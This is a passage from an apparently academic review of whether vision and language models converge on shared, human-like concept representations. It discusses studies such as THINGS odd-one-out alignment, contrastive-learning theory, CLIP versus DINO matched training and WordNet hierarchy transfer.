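However, the division into shared coarse structure and separate fine structure isn't perfectly neat. As a share of the agreement between image models, agreement between text and images was higher within categories than over all pictures. The share within categories was about the same as the share for the categories' averages, where the correlation was 0.79 for text and images and 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. The fall at ten neighbours is clearer evidence that fine structure differs, and it fits Takahashi and colleagues'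 finding that contrastive models trained without words matched people's broad groups but not individual objects.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) had already weakened the original evidence in another way, by correcting similarity measures for chance effects of network size. According to Koepke and colleagues, most signs of global convergence then disappeared, but agreement about local neighbourhoods remained. They add that these "local" neighbourhoods again covered about 1% of a small collection, so the remaining agreement was coarse.

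### Cleaner captions

Evidence is mixed on whether better language models agree more with image models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued it on tests closer to text prediction.

The captions may be responsible for some of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer self-supervised image model. The language models' agreement with DINOv3 correlated with their scores on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and often say little about what the picture shows. It rose to 0.66 with careful human descriptions, and was 0.59 when a language model cut those descriptions to about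 a tenth of their length. Accurate captions therefore seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on arithmetic problems did not correlate significantly with agreement, as one might expect if the shared structure concerns what objects and scenes are like.

Herbst and colleagues ran the coarse test, with 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their results can be right even though agreement collapses in larger collections.

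They also found that some pairs of separately trained text and image models agreed more with each other than the two halves of CLIP did, with overlaps above 0.3. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. An image model can evidently share broad neighbourhoods with a language model without training on captions. The effect of careful captions is harder to interpret, because a person who describes a picture well records more of the scene but also more of what people find worth mentioning.

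### Agreement up to a rotation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) asked whether models also act on their representations in similar ways. For each word, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction in a network's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Moving the state along the "elephant" direction, for example, should make "elephant" a more likely answer. They then looked for a single rotation that would map all of one model's directions onto another's.

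A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so if two models' word directions differed only by a rotation, the cosines between words would be the same in both. The models would have the same arrangement of words in different coordinates. Between language models from different families, a rotation transferred about 92% as much of the pattern of effects as the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew.

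The test most relevant to human-likeness used 19 image networks trained on labelled ImageNet images and no text. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on fewer than 600 category names and tried it on 120 others. Adding a language model's rotated direction for one of these 120 to an image network's internal state raised the odds of the right category about twentyfold relative to the rest. This was a partial success, since on a logarithmic scale the effect was 23% as large as that of the network's own direction. Much of what transferred was again coarse, as about two-thirds of the effect applied equally to closely related categories.

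These image networks were trained without text but with human category names, which already reflect where people draw the lines between categories. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without names, did not align with language models in this way, although their ordinary embeddings did. The rotation result is therefore weak evidence that the world fixes the categories. It fits at least as well with the idea that training networks to name things gives them a similar arrangement of names.

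### What agreement between text and photographs can show

People wrote the text and took most of the photographs. This is a problem for any argument that infers the structure of the world from agreement between the two, even strong agreement. The problem is easy to see in the PMI formula.

Suppose that wolves and dogs are equally common and that each spends half its time on grass and half on snow. In the world, the PMI of "wolf" and "snow" is then zero. But suppose people find a wolf on snow more striking, and photograph and write about it three times as often as a wolf on grass. With dogs they do the reverse. The records then look like this:

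| | Grass | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Wolf | 1/8 | 3/8 |

In both the photographs and the stories, the PMI of "wolf" and "snow" is log(0.375/0.25), or about 0.41, and that of "wolf" and "grass" is about −0.69. An image model and a text model that learned these numbers perfectly would agree exactly, but both would have learned about human attention as well as about wolves. An automatic camera that photographed every animal passing a random spot would give a PMI of zero for both pairs.

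In the Platonic argument, the world causes both the photographs and the text. The example puts a person between the world and both of them. Agreement between the models is good evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be the world, what people notice in it, or both. Making the models larger would not help, because they would then estimate the same skewed frequencies more accurately. Huh and colleagues recognise the related problem that people who build models often want them to reason as people do and may steer them towards human-like representations.

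The choice of test pictures also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that a model's capacity is unlikely to explain agreement fully, because an embedding is the product of both the model and the data it is given. It also notes that there is no consensus on what object the models are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that matching patterns of variation can't settle what a representation is about. If every wolf in a collection stands on snow, as in the earlier example, agreement between two models can't show whether they represent wolves or snow.

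The evidence counts against a strong word account, which holds that a network needs labels or captions during training to form broad groups like those in language. Self-supervised image models train without either, yet they agree with language models about such groups. Photographers choose subjects and framing but seldom control how one shade passes into the next across a leaf or a face, so the agreement on colour probably reflects the world to a considerable extent. It is harder to know whether this is also true for dogs and vehicles, and a better test would use data that people neither framed nor described.

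### What unlabelled data leave open

Even a perfectly unbiased collection would not settle every question about how to describe it. Suppose that two hidden factors produce the differences among some pictures of animals: size, z₁, and darkness of coat, z₂. They vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now define two other factors:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

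Each of these also follows a standard bell curve, and the two are also independent. A learner could therefore describe every animal by its "size plus darkness" and "size minus darkness", instead of its size and darkness, and predict exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies, so more pictures would not help it choose between the two descriptions.

Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this for disentanglement, which means recovering separate factors, such as size and colour, from unlabelled data. If one set of independent, continuously varying factors fits the data, infinitely many other sets fit it equally well, and in these sets every factor mixes all the original ones. One way to construct such a set is to reshape each original factor so that it follows a bell curve, rotate as above, and undo the reshaping. To pick out size and darkness, a learner needs something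 extra, such as a few labels, a built-in bias towards certain solutions, or pairs of pictures known to share a factor.

The theorem bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires learners to settle on a gear's speed and temperature rather than mixtures of the two. Data about gears might be enough for this if speed and temperature matter separately for some task, but that would be an added assumption of the kind the theorem shows is necessary.

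The theorem is less damaging to the idea that the world fixes groups. The rotation in the example changes the names of the factors but leaves every distance between animals the same, so measures such as RSA and the odd-one-out task would give the same results. A stretch that makes size count for more and darkness for less would change those results. Whether training rules out such stretches depends on its objective. Murphy and Brostow cite earlier proofs that training to predict a label or a word fixes an embedding only up to an invertible linear map, which allows stretches. Contrastive training can fix the embedding up to a rotation, and so fix the similarities, but it relies on a choice of which items count as matched.

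Groups with real gaps between them also survive transformations of the data better than factors do. If no animal is intermediate between a dog and a bird, any smooth, reversible transformation leaves dogs and birds in separate clusters. But cups shade into bowls, and the data alone provide no obvious place to divide them. This may partly explain why different models' broad groups match more closely than their orderings of items within those groups.

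### Groups that shared augmentations create

Contrastive learning on pictures gets its extra assumption from augmentations. HaoChen and colleagues explain its success by treating all possible augmented views as points in a graph, where two views are linked more strongly the more likely they are to come from the same photograph. Two terriers might never appear in one photograph, but close crops of them can look much alike, and chains of such links can join all the terriers into a group.

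They analyse a variant of the contrastive loss that has a convenient exact solution:

$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x')\right)^2\right]$$

Here f(x) is the embedding of a view, x⁺ is another view of the same photograph, and x′ is a view drawn at random. Completing the square shows that the loss is lowest when f(x)·f(x′) is as close as possible to P(x, x′)/(P(x)P(x′)), where P(x, x′) is the probability of drawing x and x′ as a matched pair. The logarithm of this ratio is the PMI from the Platonic argument, except that "occurring together" here means being two views of one photograph, which depends on the augmentations.

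The dogs and wolves make a graph small enough to solve by hand, with four equally common kinds of view: dog on grass, dog on snow, wolf on grass and wolf on snow. A view's partner has probability p of looking like the same animal on the other ground, perhaps because colour distortion has made grass and snow hard to tell apart. It has probability q of looking like the other animal on the same ground, perhaps because a crop has kept the snow but only a patch of grey fur. Otherwise, it looks like the same animal on the same ground.

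With a (animal) and b (ground) equal to +1 or −1 as before, the best embedding is

$$f = (1,\ \alpha a,\ \beta b,\ \gamma ab), \quad \alpha^2 = 1-2q,\quad \beta^2 = 1-2p,\quad \gamma^2 = 1-2p-2q$$

With p = 0.30 and q = 0.05, for example, these squares are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. For a dog on grass and a dog on snow, the product of the embeddings is 1 + 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.2. The target ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.25, which is also 1.2. The augmentations have set the α and β that the photographs themselves left open:

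| Augmentations | p | q | α (animal) | β (ground) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often disguise the ground | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Disguise both equally | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Often disguise the animal | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

If the embedding has room for only one number besides the constant, that number encodes the animal in the top row and the ground in the bottom row. The network therefore divides the same photographs into two different pairs of groups, without using any labels.

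p and q depend on how things look as well as on the augmentations people choose, so the human choice of augmentations doesn't settle the argument in favour of the selection account. The same crop and colour change apply to every photograph, whatever it shows, and hardly any crop of a dog looks like a crop of a lorry. Links between dogs and lorries will therefore be weak under almost any ordinary augmentation, while links between dogs and wolves, or between breeds of dog, could easily change with the choice of augmentations. The theory thus implies that the world has more influence on coarse structure, while choices made in training have more influence on fine structure.

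It also relies on more than the pictures in a real collection. Two photographs of different terriers almost never yield views that match pixel for pixel, so a graph built only from ImageNet's photographs would split into more than a million separate pieces, one for each photograph. Different terriers are linked only if the graph includes every picture that could have been taken, or if the network treats nearly identical views as the same. In the second case, what counts as nearly identical depends partly on the network, because the photographs and augmentations don't fully determine it.

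## Comparisons of models already trained

If the theory of contrastive learning is right, networks trained without words should match people's broad groups more easily than their finer distinctions. Researchers can check this by collecting networks that various laboratories have already trained and scoring them all against the same human judgements. This takes little computing and covers far more networks than one team could train. But laboratories rarely change one thing at a time, so a difference between two networks' scores usually has several possible causes.

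### Better classifiers, no more human

Muttenthaler and colleagues scored more than 70 networks on the odd-one-out answers from THINGS. The networks' accuracy at naming ImageNet pictures barely predicted their agreement with people (the correlation was 0.099). The form of the task probably doesn't explain this, because the correlation was 0.70 on triplets they built from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, by taking two pictures from one broad class and a third from another. Better classifiers therefore tend to be better at finding the odd one out when labels define it, but people's choices also depend on other things.

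The choice of loss had a much clearer effect. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, agreed with people on 50.9% of triplets when trained on ImageNet's labels with the plain label loss. Agreement was 45.8% with label smoothing, which reserves a little of the target probability for the wrong labels, and 52.8% with a loss based on cosines. SimCLR, which used the same architecture and pictures but no labels, reached 47.3%. Changing the loss thus moved the score by up to 7 points, about twice the gap between SimCLR and the plain label loss. Even that gap may be slightly too large, because the label-supervised network was scored on the better of two layers and SimCLR on only one.

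The self-supervised task mattered too. All seven self-supervised models were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet's pictures. RotNet, which learns to tell how far a picture has been turned, and Jigsaw, which learns to put shuffled pieces back in order, scored just under 40%. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which match two views of a picture without directly pushing different pictures apart, scored about 42%. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which do push them apart, scored between 47% and 48%, although they were worse at classifying ImageNet. These gaps come from the way researchers set up the training, since all seven models learned from the same photographs without labels or captions. That setup is the sort of human choice central to the selection account.

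### What a linear reweighting recovers

A network can record a property that people care about and still give it too little weight. The linear transformation that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to human answers can correct this. It multiplies each embedding x by a matrix W before the comparison:

$$S_{ij} = (Wx_i)\cdot(Wx_j)$$

They then modelled the probability that a person pairs pictures a and b, leaving the third as the odd one out, as

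$$p(a,b) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab})}{\exp(S_{ij})+\exp(S_{ik})+\exp(S_{jk})}$$

where i, j and k are the three pictures in the triplet. The fitting procedure looks for the W that makes the recorded human answers most probable, with a penalty on large entries.

The dogs and wolves show how W can change the odd one out. With α = 1 and β = 3, the embedding (αa, βb) groups the images by ground. A dog on grass is (1, 3), a dog on snow is (1, −3) and a wolf on snow is (−1, −3). The two animals on snow have a similarity of −1 + 9 = 8, and the two dogs have a similarity of 1 − 9 = −8, so the odd one out is the dog on grass. If W multiplies the first number by 3 and divides the second by 3, the embeddings become (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The two similarities swap, and the odd one out is now the wolf, which most people would probably choose. This works only because the original embedding already encoded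 the animal. If α were zero, no W could recover it.

For a ResNet-50, W has over four million entries and could easily memorise answers, so the test on held-back objects matters. That test used about 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing. The same W also improved the RSA correlation on two other sets of pictures, which people had arranged on a screen by similarity. This suggests that W captures something fairly general about how much weight people give to different properties.

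| Model | Training pictures | Words in training | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotNet | ImageNet, 1.3 million | None | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Barlow Twins | ImageNet, 1.3 million | None | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| SimCLR | ImageNet, 1.3 million | None | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, plain label loss | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1,000 names | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| CLIP, a large version | 400 million from the web | Captions | 46.7% | 60.6% |
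| Large model trained on JFT | About 3 billion | About 30,000 names | 53.9% | 61.2% |

SimCLR ends up performing as well as the label-supervised network. For the distinctions this task tests, ImageNet's names seem to have affected how strongly the network represented things more than which things it represented. That counts against the word account, at least where the words are bare category names. But W came from human answers, which are partly verbal, and it may have picked out visual features that correlate with verbal distinctions. SimCLR's 56.4% therefore shows that its embedding contains such features, but it doesn't show that the network groups things by them. Barlow Twins and RotNet stayed near 51%, so weighting doesn't explain every shortfall.

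Before the adjustment, this version of CLIP agreed with people about as often as SimCLR did and less often than the label-supervised ResNet-50, but afterwards it was more than 4 points ahead of both. Its low score before the adjustment seems to come mainly from ambiguous triplets. On triplets where people's choices are very consistent, image-text models made almost no errors even without the adjustment, while ImageNet networks made many.

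The models' ranking also changes from one property to another, which an average over all triplets doesn't show. For triplets that depend on vehicles, ResNets with the cosine-based loss ranked highest before the adjustment, and image-text models were among the worst. For an animal-related property, image-text models did well and ImageNet networks did worst.

Size and architecture still made little difference after reweighting. The best-controlled comparison covered 16 convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. All 16 learned from the same pictures and names with the same loss. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.7% to 80.8%, but their agreement with people stayed between 54.9% and 56.1%. Most vision transformers, the patch-based design that DINO also uses, agreed with people on only 48% to 51% of triplets when they learned from the same pictures. They were trained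 with other losses or settings, so it isn't clear that the design caused the lower agreement. Still, the evidence that architecture matters little is stronger for convolutional networks than for networks in general.

The image-text models were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion pictures, but all scored about 60% to 61.5%, so more data made little difference within that range. A model fitted directly to the human answers reaches about 64%. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that even larger collections would close the gap, and suggest that networks may need an additional form of supervision.

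### Matching objects one by one

Random triplets mostly test coarse structure. If the 27 broad categories of THINGS were equal in size, only one random triplet in 729 would contain three objects from the same category. The categories are unequal, so the true share is higher, but odd-one-out accuracy still depends little on how a network arranges objects within a category, such as animals. The matching rate is a much harder test of that arrangement.

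Takahashi and colleagues applied it to 27 models: six label-supervised, five self-supervised, five self-supervised at first and then trained on names, eight versions of CLIP, and three untrained networks. In the table, "best fit" is the solution with the smallest mismatch, and "most correct" is the one with the highest rate.

| Training | RSA correlation | Matching rate, best fit | Matching rate, most correct | Category matching rate, most correct |
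|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting hidden patches (MAE) | 0.1 | Chance | Chance | About 15%, chance |
| Contrastive, no words (SimCLR, SEER) | About 0.4 | Chance | At most 1.5% | About 25% |
| Names | About 0.4 | About 10% for some, chance for others | About 10% for most | Above 40% for most |
| Captions (CLIP) | About 0.5 | About 20% for the best, chance for others | About 10% or more for most | Above 40% for most |

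The contrastive models and the label-supervised ones have nearly the same RSA scores but very different matching rates. One version of CLIP matched 26.2% of the 1,854 objects, while a SimCLR network matched none. The CLIP model's wrong matches were often related in meaning to the correct object.

The most useful evidence for the view that human words explain the resemblance comes from comparing networks before and after they learned names. Two SimCLR networks that had scored at chance rose to about 10% after further training on ImageNet's names. The pictures were the same in both stages, so the improvement must come from the names or from the extra training. The same further training raised MAE's RSA correlation from about 0.1 to about 0.25.

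A shortage of pictures doesn't explain the failure of the self-supervised models. SEER learned from a billion pictures without words, and its most accurate solution matched 1.46% of the objects. One of the best versions of CLIP learned from only 12 million captioned pictures and matched about 20%. None of the three CLIP versions that Takahashi and colleagues single out as especially good was trained on the largest collection they tested.

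They describe SEER's 1.46% as chance. That slightly understates the result, because 1.46% is 27 objects, and the best of 500 random pairings would usually match only five or six correctly. Coarse structure could explain part of the excess, since a search that often finds the right category will sometimes find the right object by luck. SEER still scores far below the models trained with words.

However, many label-supervised and CLIP models were also at chance in their best-fit solutions. For most of these models, the 500 runs of the search included a solution that matched about 10% of the objects correctly, but another solution with far fewer correct matches fitted the distances better. Labels and captions therefore seem to bring a network's fine structure closer to the human one, but often not close enough to identify objects reliably.

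In a separate test of broad groups, Takahashi and colleagues compared each model's clusters with 20 of the THINGS categories. They used adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 when two groupings agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. The contrastive models scored about as well as the label-supervised ones and improved only slightly when they learned names afterwards. MAE, which isn't trained to treat two altered views of a photograph as the same thing, scored poorly. Even broad human-like groups therefore don't follow from photographs alone, and seem to need a suitable training task as well.

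SimCLR does poorly on matching but scores well after reweighting. Matching uses the raw distances, so a network that records the right properties with the wrong weights can score poorly. SimCLR may lack the fine distinctions that people make, or it may give them too little weight to affect the distances. Repeating the matching on reweighted embeddings would help show which is true.

Neither comparison included DINO or its successors. DINOv3 shares broad neighbourhoods with language models although it learned without captions, so SimCLR and SEER may not show the limit of what a network can learn without words.

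### Visual and semantic dimensions

Scores like these measure how far a network departs from human judgement but don't identify the properties responsible. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for those properties by treating a network as a participant in the experiment. They computed the answers of VGG-16, an older label-supervised network, to 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. They then fitted the same kind of model to the network's answers and to 4.7 million human answers. The model needed 70 properties, or "dimensions", for the network and 68 for people.

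Two experts judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "white" or "round", mainly semantic, such as "food-related", or a mixture, without knowing which dimensions came from people. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Most human dimensions were semantic, while a larger share of the network's were visual or mixed. Participants' instructions don't seem to explain this difference. When Mahner and colleagues told one group to focus on the object and another to focus on the whole picture, choices matched about as closely between the groups as within them.

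The overall correlation between VGG-16 and people in representational similarity analysis (RSA) was 0.55, but dimensions that looked similar could contain rather different things. For example, some animals scored very low on the network's animal dimension, while cages and mesh, which people don't confuse with animals, scored high. That may be because cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals, which makes them useful clues for a network that has to name what is in the picture.

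Networks can also pick the same odd one out as people for a different reason. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recorded which removal most changed the probability of each choice, across 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual or mixed ones mattered most for the network, even on many triplets where both made the same choice. For example, a network might separate a lemon from two hammers by colour and roundness, while a person separates food from tools. Agreement on these choices can therefore overstate how alike the underlying groupings are.

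The visual bias found in VGG-16 also appeared in two other label-supervised networks, in Barlow Twins, which was trained without words, and in CLIP. Category names evidently aren't enough to remove it. The bias was smaller in CLIP, as expected if words help reduce it, but CLIP had also learned from about 300 times as many pictures as the ImageNet networks. Mahner and colleagues therefore suggest trying to reduce the bias both by training on several kinds of data, such as pictures with text, and by using larger, more diverse collections.

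### Language models as participants

If meaning dominates people's answers, a model that has learned only from text might give similar ones. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about the THINGS objects from language models. ChatGPT-3.5 judged written descriptions of the objects. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early multimodal model (one that accepts pictures as well as text), judged the photographs.

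Du and colleagues fitted 66 dimensions to the answers, and most of their results resembled those from people. The dimensions were interpretable, and objects with related meanings clustered together. The dimensions also aligned with activity in areas of the human brain that respond strongly to bodies, faces and places. According to Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, multimodal models were more consistent with human choices than the other models in the comparison. This might be because pictures supply something that text lacks, but ChatGPT and Gemini differ in much more than access to pictures.

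*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the internal representations of language models as they inferred which concept a text referred to. Representations learned purely by predicting text were enough to predict human behavioural judgements and aligned closely with patterns of brain activity.

Both results suggest that text is enough to produce much of the structure in people's judgements of nameable objects. But text also carries information about the world, and the results don't show that a network with access to pictures needs text. The odd-one-out task also gives a language model an advantage over an image network. The language model can use what people have written about which things belong together, possibly including published results from THINGS, whereas the image network's score comes entirely from distances between embeddings.

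### Words, amount of data and kind of data

Unlike SimCLR, CLIP learned from captions. It also learned from far more pictures, and from a different kind of picture, which its makers found by searching for text. Any of these differences might explain why its categories are closer to human ones. Comparing some other pairs of models narrows the possibilities.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
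| SimCLR and the label-supervised ResNet-50 | Names and training task | 56.4% and 56.0% odd-one-out agreement after reweighting |
| SimCLR before and after learning names | Names and extra training | Matching rate rises from chance to about 10% in two networks |
| SimCLR and SEER | Number and kind of pictures, architecture | RSA correlation of about 0.4 for both |
| A small vision transformer trained on the usual ImageNet and on the full collection | Number and kind of pictures, number of names | 48.3% and 56.6% odd-one-out agreement after reweighting |
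| SEER and CLIP trained on 12 million pairs | Captions, number and kind of pictures, architecture | Matching rates of at most 1.5% and about 20% |

The amount of data alone is the weakest explanation. SEER was trained on several hundred times as many pictures as SimCLR but was no more human-like by RSA, and CLIP trained on 12 million pairs beat SEER with about a hundredth of the pictures. The small vision transformer improved a great deal when trained on the full ImageNet, but the full set also has many more category names and a wider range of subjects. A larger transformer from the same source did not improve, scoring 51.4% with the usual ImageNet and 51.3% with the full one.

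The effect of words is harder to separate from the effect of the kind of pictures, because words also influence which photographs enter a captioned collection. The JFT model raises a similar problem for labels, since it was trained with both more category names and more varied pictures than the ImageNet networks. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for architecture or for the diversity of the training pictures.

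Controlled training can remove some of these differences. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares networks with the same architecture, training data and random starting points. Networks trained on a language model's embeddings fitted people's similarity judgements of natural scenes better than networks trained on category labels. Both learned from words, so the result suggests an advantage of rich descriptions over category names. Measuring the effect of having any words requires a third network trained on the same pictures without words.

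## Experiments that train on the same pictures with and without words

To test what captions do, researchers train two networks of the same design on the same pictures, one with captions and one without, and score both on the same tasks. If the network trained with captions does better, the pictures can't be the reason. This matched training is a stronger test than comparing CLIP with SimCLR, because those two models learned from different pictures.

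Even a perfectly matched comparison has two problems. The model trained without captions still learns from pictures chosen because they had captions, so words may have influenced which pictures it sees. It also needs another training task, such as matching two crops of the same photograph. The experiment therefore compares captions with that particular task, and a different task might have done better or worse.

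### How a caption moves a picture's embedding

CLIP's loss never compares two pictures directly, so captions can bring pictures together only by way of the text embeddings. Let z be a picture's embedding, t_c the embedding of its own caption, and p_k the probability that the model currently gives to caption k as the match for this picture. Differentiating the part of the loss that finds the right caption for a picture shows that training pushes z in the direction

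$$t_c - \sum_k p_k\,t_k$$

Training pushes each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from a weighted average of all the caption embeddings in the batch, in which the most easily confused captions count most. "A terrier asleep" and "our terrier at the beach" have similar text embeddings, so training pushes the embeddings of their two pictures in similar directions and they move closer together, even if one picture shows a dark sofa and the other shows bright sand.

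The dog and wolf photographs show how far this can go. Their embeddings, (a, 3b), initially group them by ground. Suppose each photograph is captioned "dog" or "wolf", and each word's embedding is the average of the embeddings of the photographs it describes. The ground cancels out in these averages, leaving (1, 0) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "wolf". If each photograph is then moved in the direction from the other caption to its own, by 1.5 times the distance between the captions, the dogs move from (1, ±3) to (4, ±3) and the wolves from (−1, ±3) to (−4, ±3).

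| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs on different ground | −0.80 | 0.28 |
| A dog and a wolf on the same ground | 0.80 | −0.28 |

In this simplified case, the captions have changed the grouping from ground to animal by leaving out the ground. Captions that named only the ground would have strengthened the original grouping. Captions that named both, such as "dog on snow", would have left it unchanged, because each photograph would have moved further in its original direction.

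In a real network, each training step changes weights that all the pictures share, so pushing one terrier's embedding also moves the embeddings of terriers without captions. The network can also learn features that its embedding didn't contain before, which pushing fixed embeddings can't do.

### A hierarchy that starts in the pictures

Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, found that the hierarchy of human categories mostly passes from the pictures to the text. The reverse might seem more likely because captions name things at several levels. For example, one person writes "labrador" under a photograph, and another writes "dog" under a similar one.

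Nguyen and colleagues tested whether each concept is more similar to everything below it in WordNet's tree than to anything on another branch. "Dog", for example, should be closer to "labrador" and "corgi" than to "cat". The violation rate at "dog" is the share of concepts on other branches that are at least as close to it as its least similar descendant is, with an allowance for outliers. For pictures, they represented each concept by the average of its ImageNet photographs. They compared the violation rate with the rate for a tree with shuffled concepts.

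| Representation of the pictures | Violation rate | Rate with a shuffled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained CLIP network | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP network | 3.0% | 32.9% |

Raw pixels already follow the tree to some extent. The text half of an untrained CLIP does much worse than the image half, and reaches low rates only after training. To explain how it gets there, Nguyen and colleagues held the picture embeddings fixed and solved for the best text embeddings. With a simplified contrastive loss, the best embedding for a word k is proportional to

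$$\bar z_k - \xi_k\,\bar z$$

where z̄_k is the average of the pictures with caption k, z̄ is the average of all the pictures, and ξ_k is a number that depends on how common the caption is. People write "dog" under labradors and corgis alike, so the embedding of "dog" moves towards the middle of the dogs, while "labrador" moves towards the labradors. The text thus copies the arrangement of the pictures. They proved a similar result for the kind of loss CLIP uses, provided that a penalty on large embeddings is strong enough.

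The pairing of words and pictures still matters. In a synthetic test, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled which pictures went with the broader terms without changing how often each term appeared, and the violations in the text rose substantially. Their model gives the same embedding to every word that appears in no caption.

They also worked out a single step from text back to pictures. Averaging over pictures that share a caption reduced the random variation in the updated picture embeddings, much as the ground cancelled out for the dogs and wolves. Captions could therefore sharpen a tree that is already roughly present in the pictures.

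This is some evidence against the simplest version of the view that words explain the categories, in which the tree comes from language and not from the pictures, but it doesn't settle much else. Average pixels probably reflect things like the green behind animals and the grey behind vehicles, so the rough tree could come from the world or from how photographers and dataset makers chose ImageNet's pictures. The fall from 28% to 3% also isn't evidence that captions are necessary, because every trained model in the study had learned from captions. A network trained on the same pictures without captions might do as well.

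### Cars, birds and flowers

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million pictures from DataComp, a collection of captioned pictures. Both used the same vision transformer and made 20 passes through the pictures. The researchers then kept each network fixed and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings for several sets of labelled pictures. The table also gives their results for the original CLIP and DINO, which were trained on very different collections.

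| Categories to tell apart | Matched, with captions | Matched, without | Original CLIP | Original DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's thousand | 65.8% | 66.4% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Ten broad classes (CIFAR-10) | 90.7% | 92.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% | 80.8% | 61.2% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% | 74.9% | 71.0% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% | 89.7% | 83.2% |

CLIP's lead on cars is about 20 points in both the original and the matched pair, so it can't come mainly from CLIP's larger collection of pictures. Its lead on flowers disappears once the pictures match, so that lead probably came from the pictures. For birds, the gap is wider in the matched pair than in the original. The original DINO learned from ImageNet, which includes many species of bird, and this may have made up for some of what it would have learned from captions.

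Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions and that the amount of data determines performance on general classification. The car and bird results support the claim about fine distinctions, but the results on flowers don't fit it, and neither do those on ImageNet, which includes a hundred-odd breeds of dog. A better explanation may be that captions help with the distinctions people bother to write down. Someone selling a car usually gives its make and model, while someone posting a photograph of a flower may just write "flowers". Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but deleting the model names from the captions and training again would be an easy way to do so.

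SimCLR's failure to match individual objects could mean that it lacks fine distinctions or that it gives them too little weight. A linear classifier can correct the weights, so DINO's 54.1% on cars suggests that some of the detail is missing, or at least too faint for the classifier to learn from the examples it had.

DINO differs from CLIP in more than its lack of captions, however. It usually learns by matching small crops of a picture with larger ones. A small crop might show only a car's door or wheel, which many car models share, so the task may teach the network to ignore what separates one model from another. Some of the 20 points could therefore come from the crops rather than the lack of captions.

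### What each network treats as similar

Classification scores show what information a network records but not how it groups things. Liu and colleagues therefore searched the 10 million pictures for pairs with a cosine above 0.8 in one network and below 0.5 in the other. In the examples they show, CLIP grouped pictures of the same kind of object in different styles, while DINO grouped pictures with similar colours or styles. The word account predicts this difference, which resembles the visual bias that Mahner and colleagues found in networks compared with people.

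The numerical check is less convincing. For pictures of simple patterns such as grids and dots, the average cosine was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. Liu and colleagues take the lower figure to mean that DINO separates patterns better. But the difference is tiny, and average cosines are hard to compare between networks because one network may spread all its embeddings more widely than the other. The difference was larger for pictures of single letters and digits (0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP), but that result is more relevant to reading than to objects.

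### Answering questions about pictures

Liu and colleagues also connected each network to a language model, trained the combination to answer questions about pictures, and tested it on 20 sets of questions. With the language model Vicuna, CLIP and DINO performed almost equally well. Both answered 46.2% of general questions correctly, and on reasoning questions CLIP scored 41.2% and DINO 41.5%. CLIP was clearly ahead only on questions about text visible in the picture, where it scored 47.5% to DINO's 40.0%.

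A near-tie makes sense here because the language model supplies the verbal knowledge, such as the fact that terriers and beagles are both dogs. The image network only has to pass on enough detail to tell what is in the picture. Training the combined system can also adjust for the way each network arranges its embeddings. Question answering is therefore a poor test of whether an image network groups things as people do.

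But the result depends on the language model. With Qwen2 instead of Vicuna, CLIP scored higher on general questions, 57.9% to 54.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 makes better use of what CLIP represents.

They also replaced CLIP's text network, which starts with no knowledge of language, with a fixed copy of Vicuna, a pretrained language model. The average score fell slightly, from 41.4% to 40.5%, so the pretrained model did not produce a better image network, at least by this measure. Whatever captions contribute here seems to depend mostly on which captions go with which pictures.

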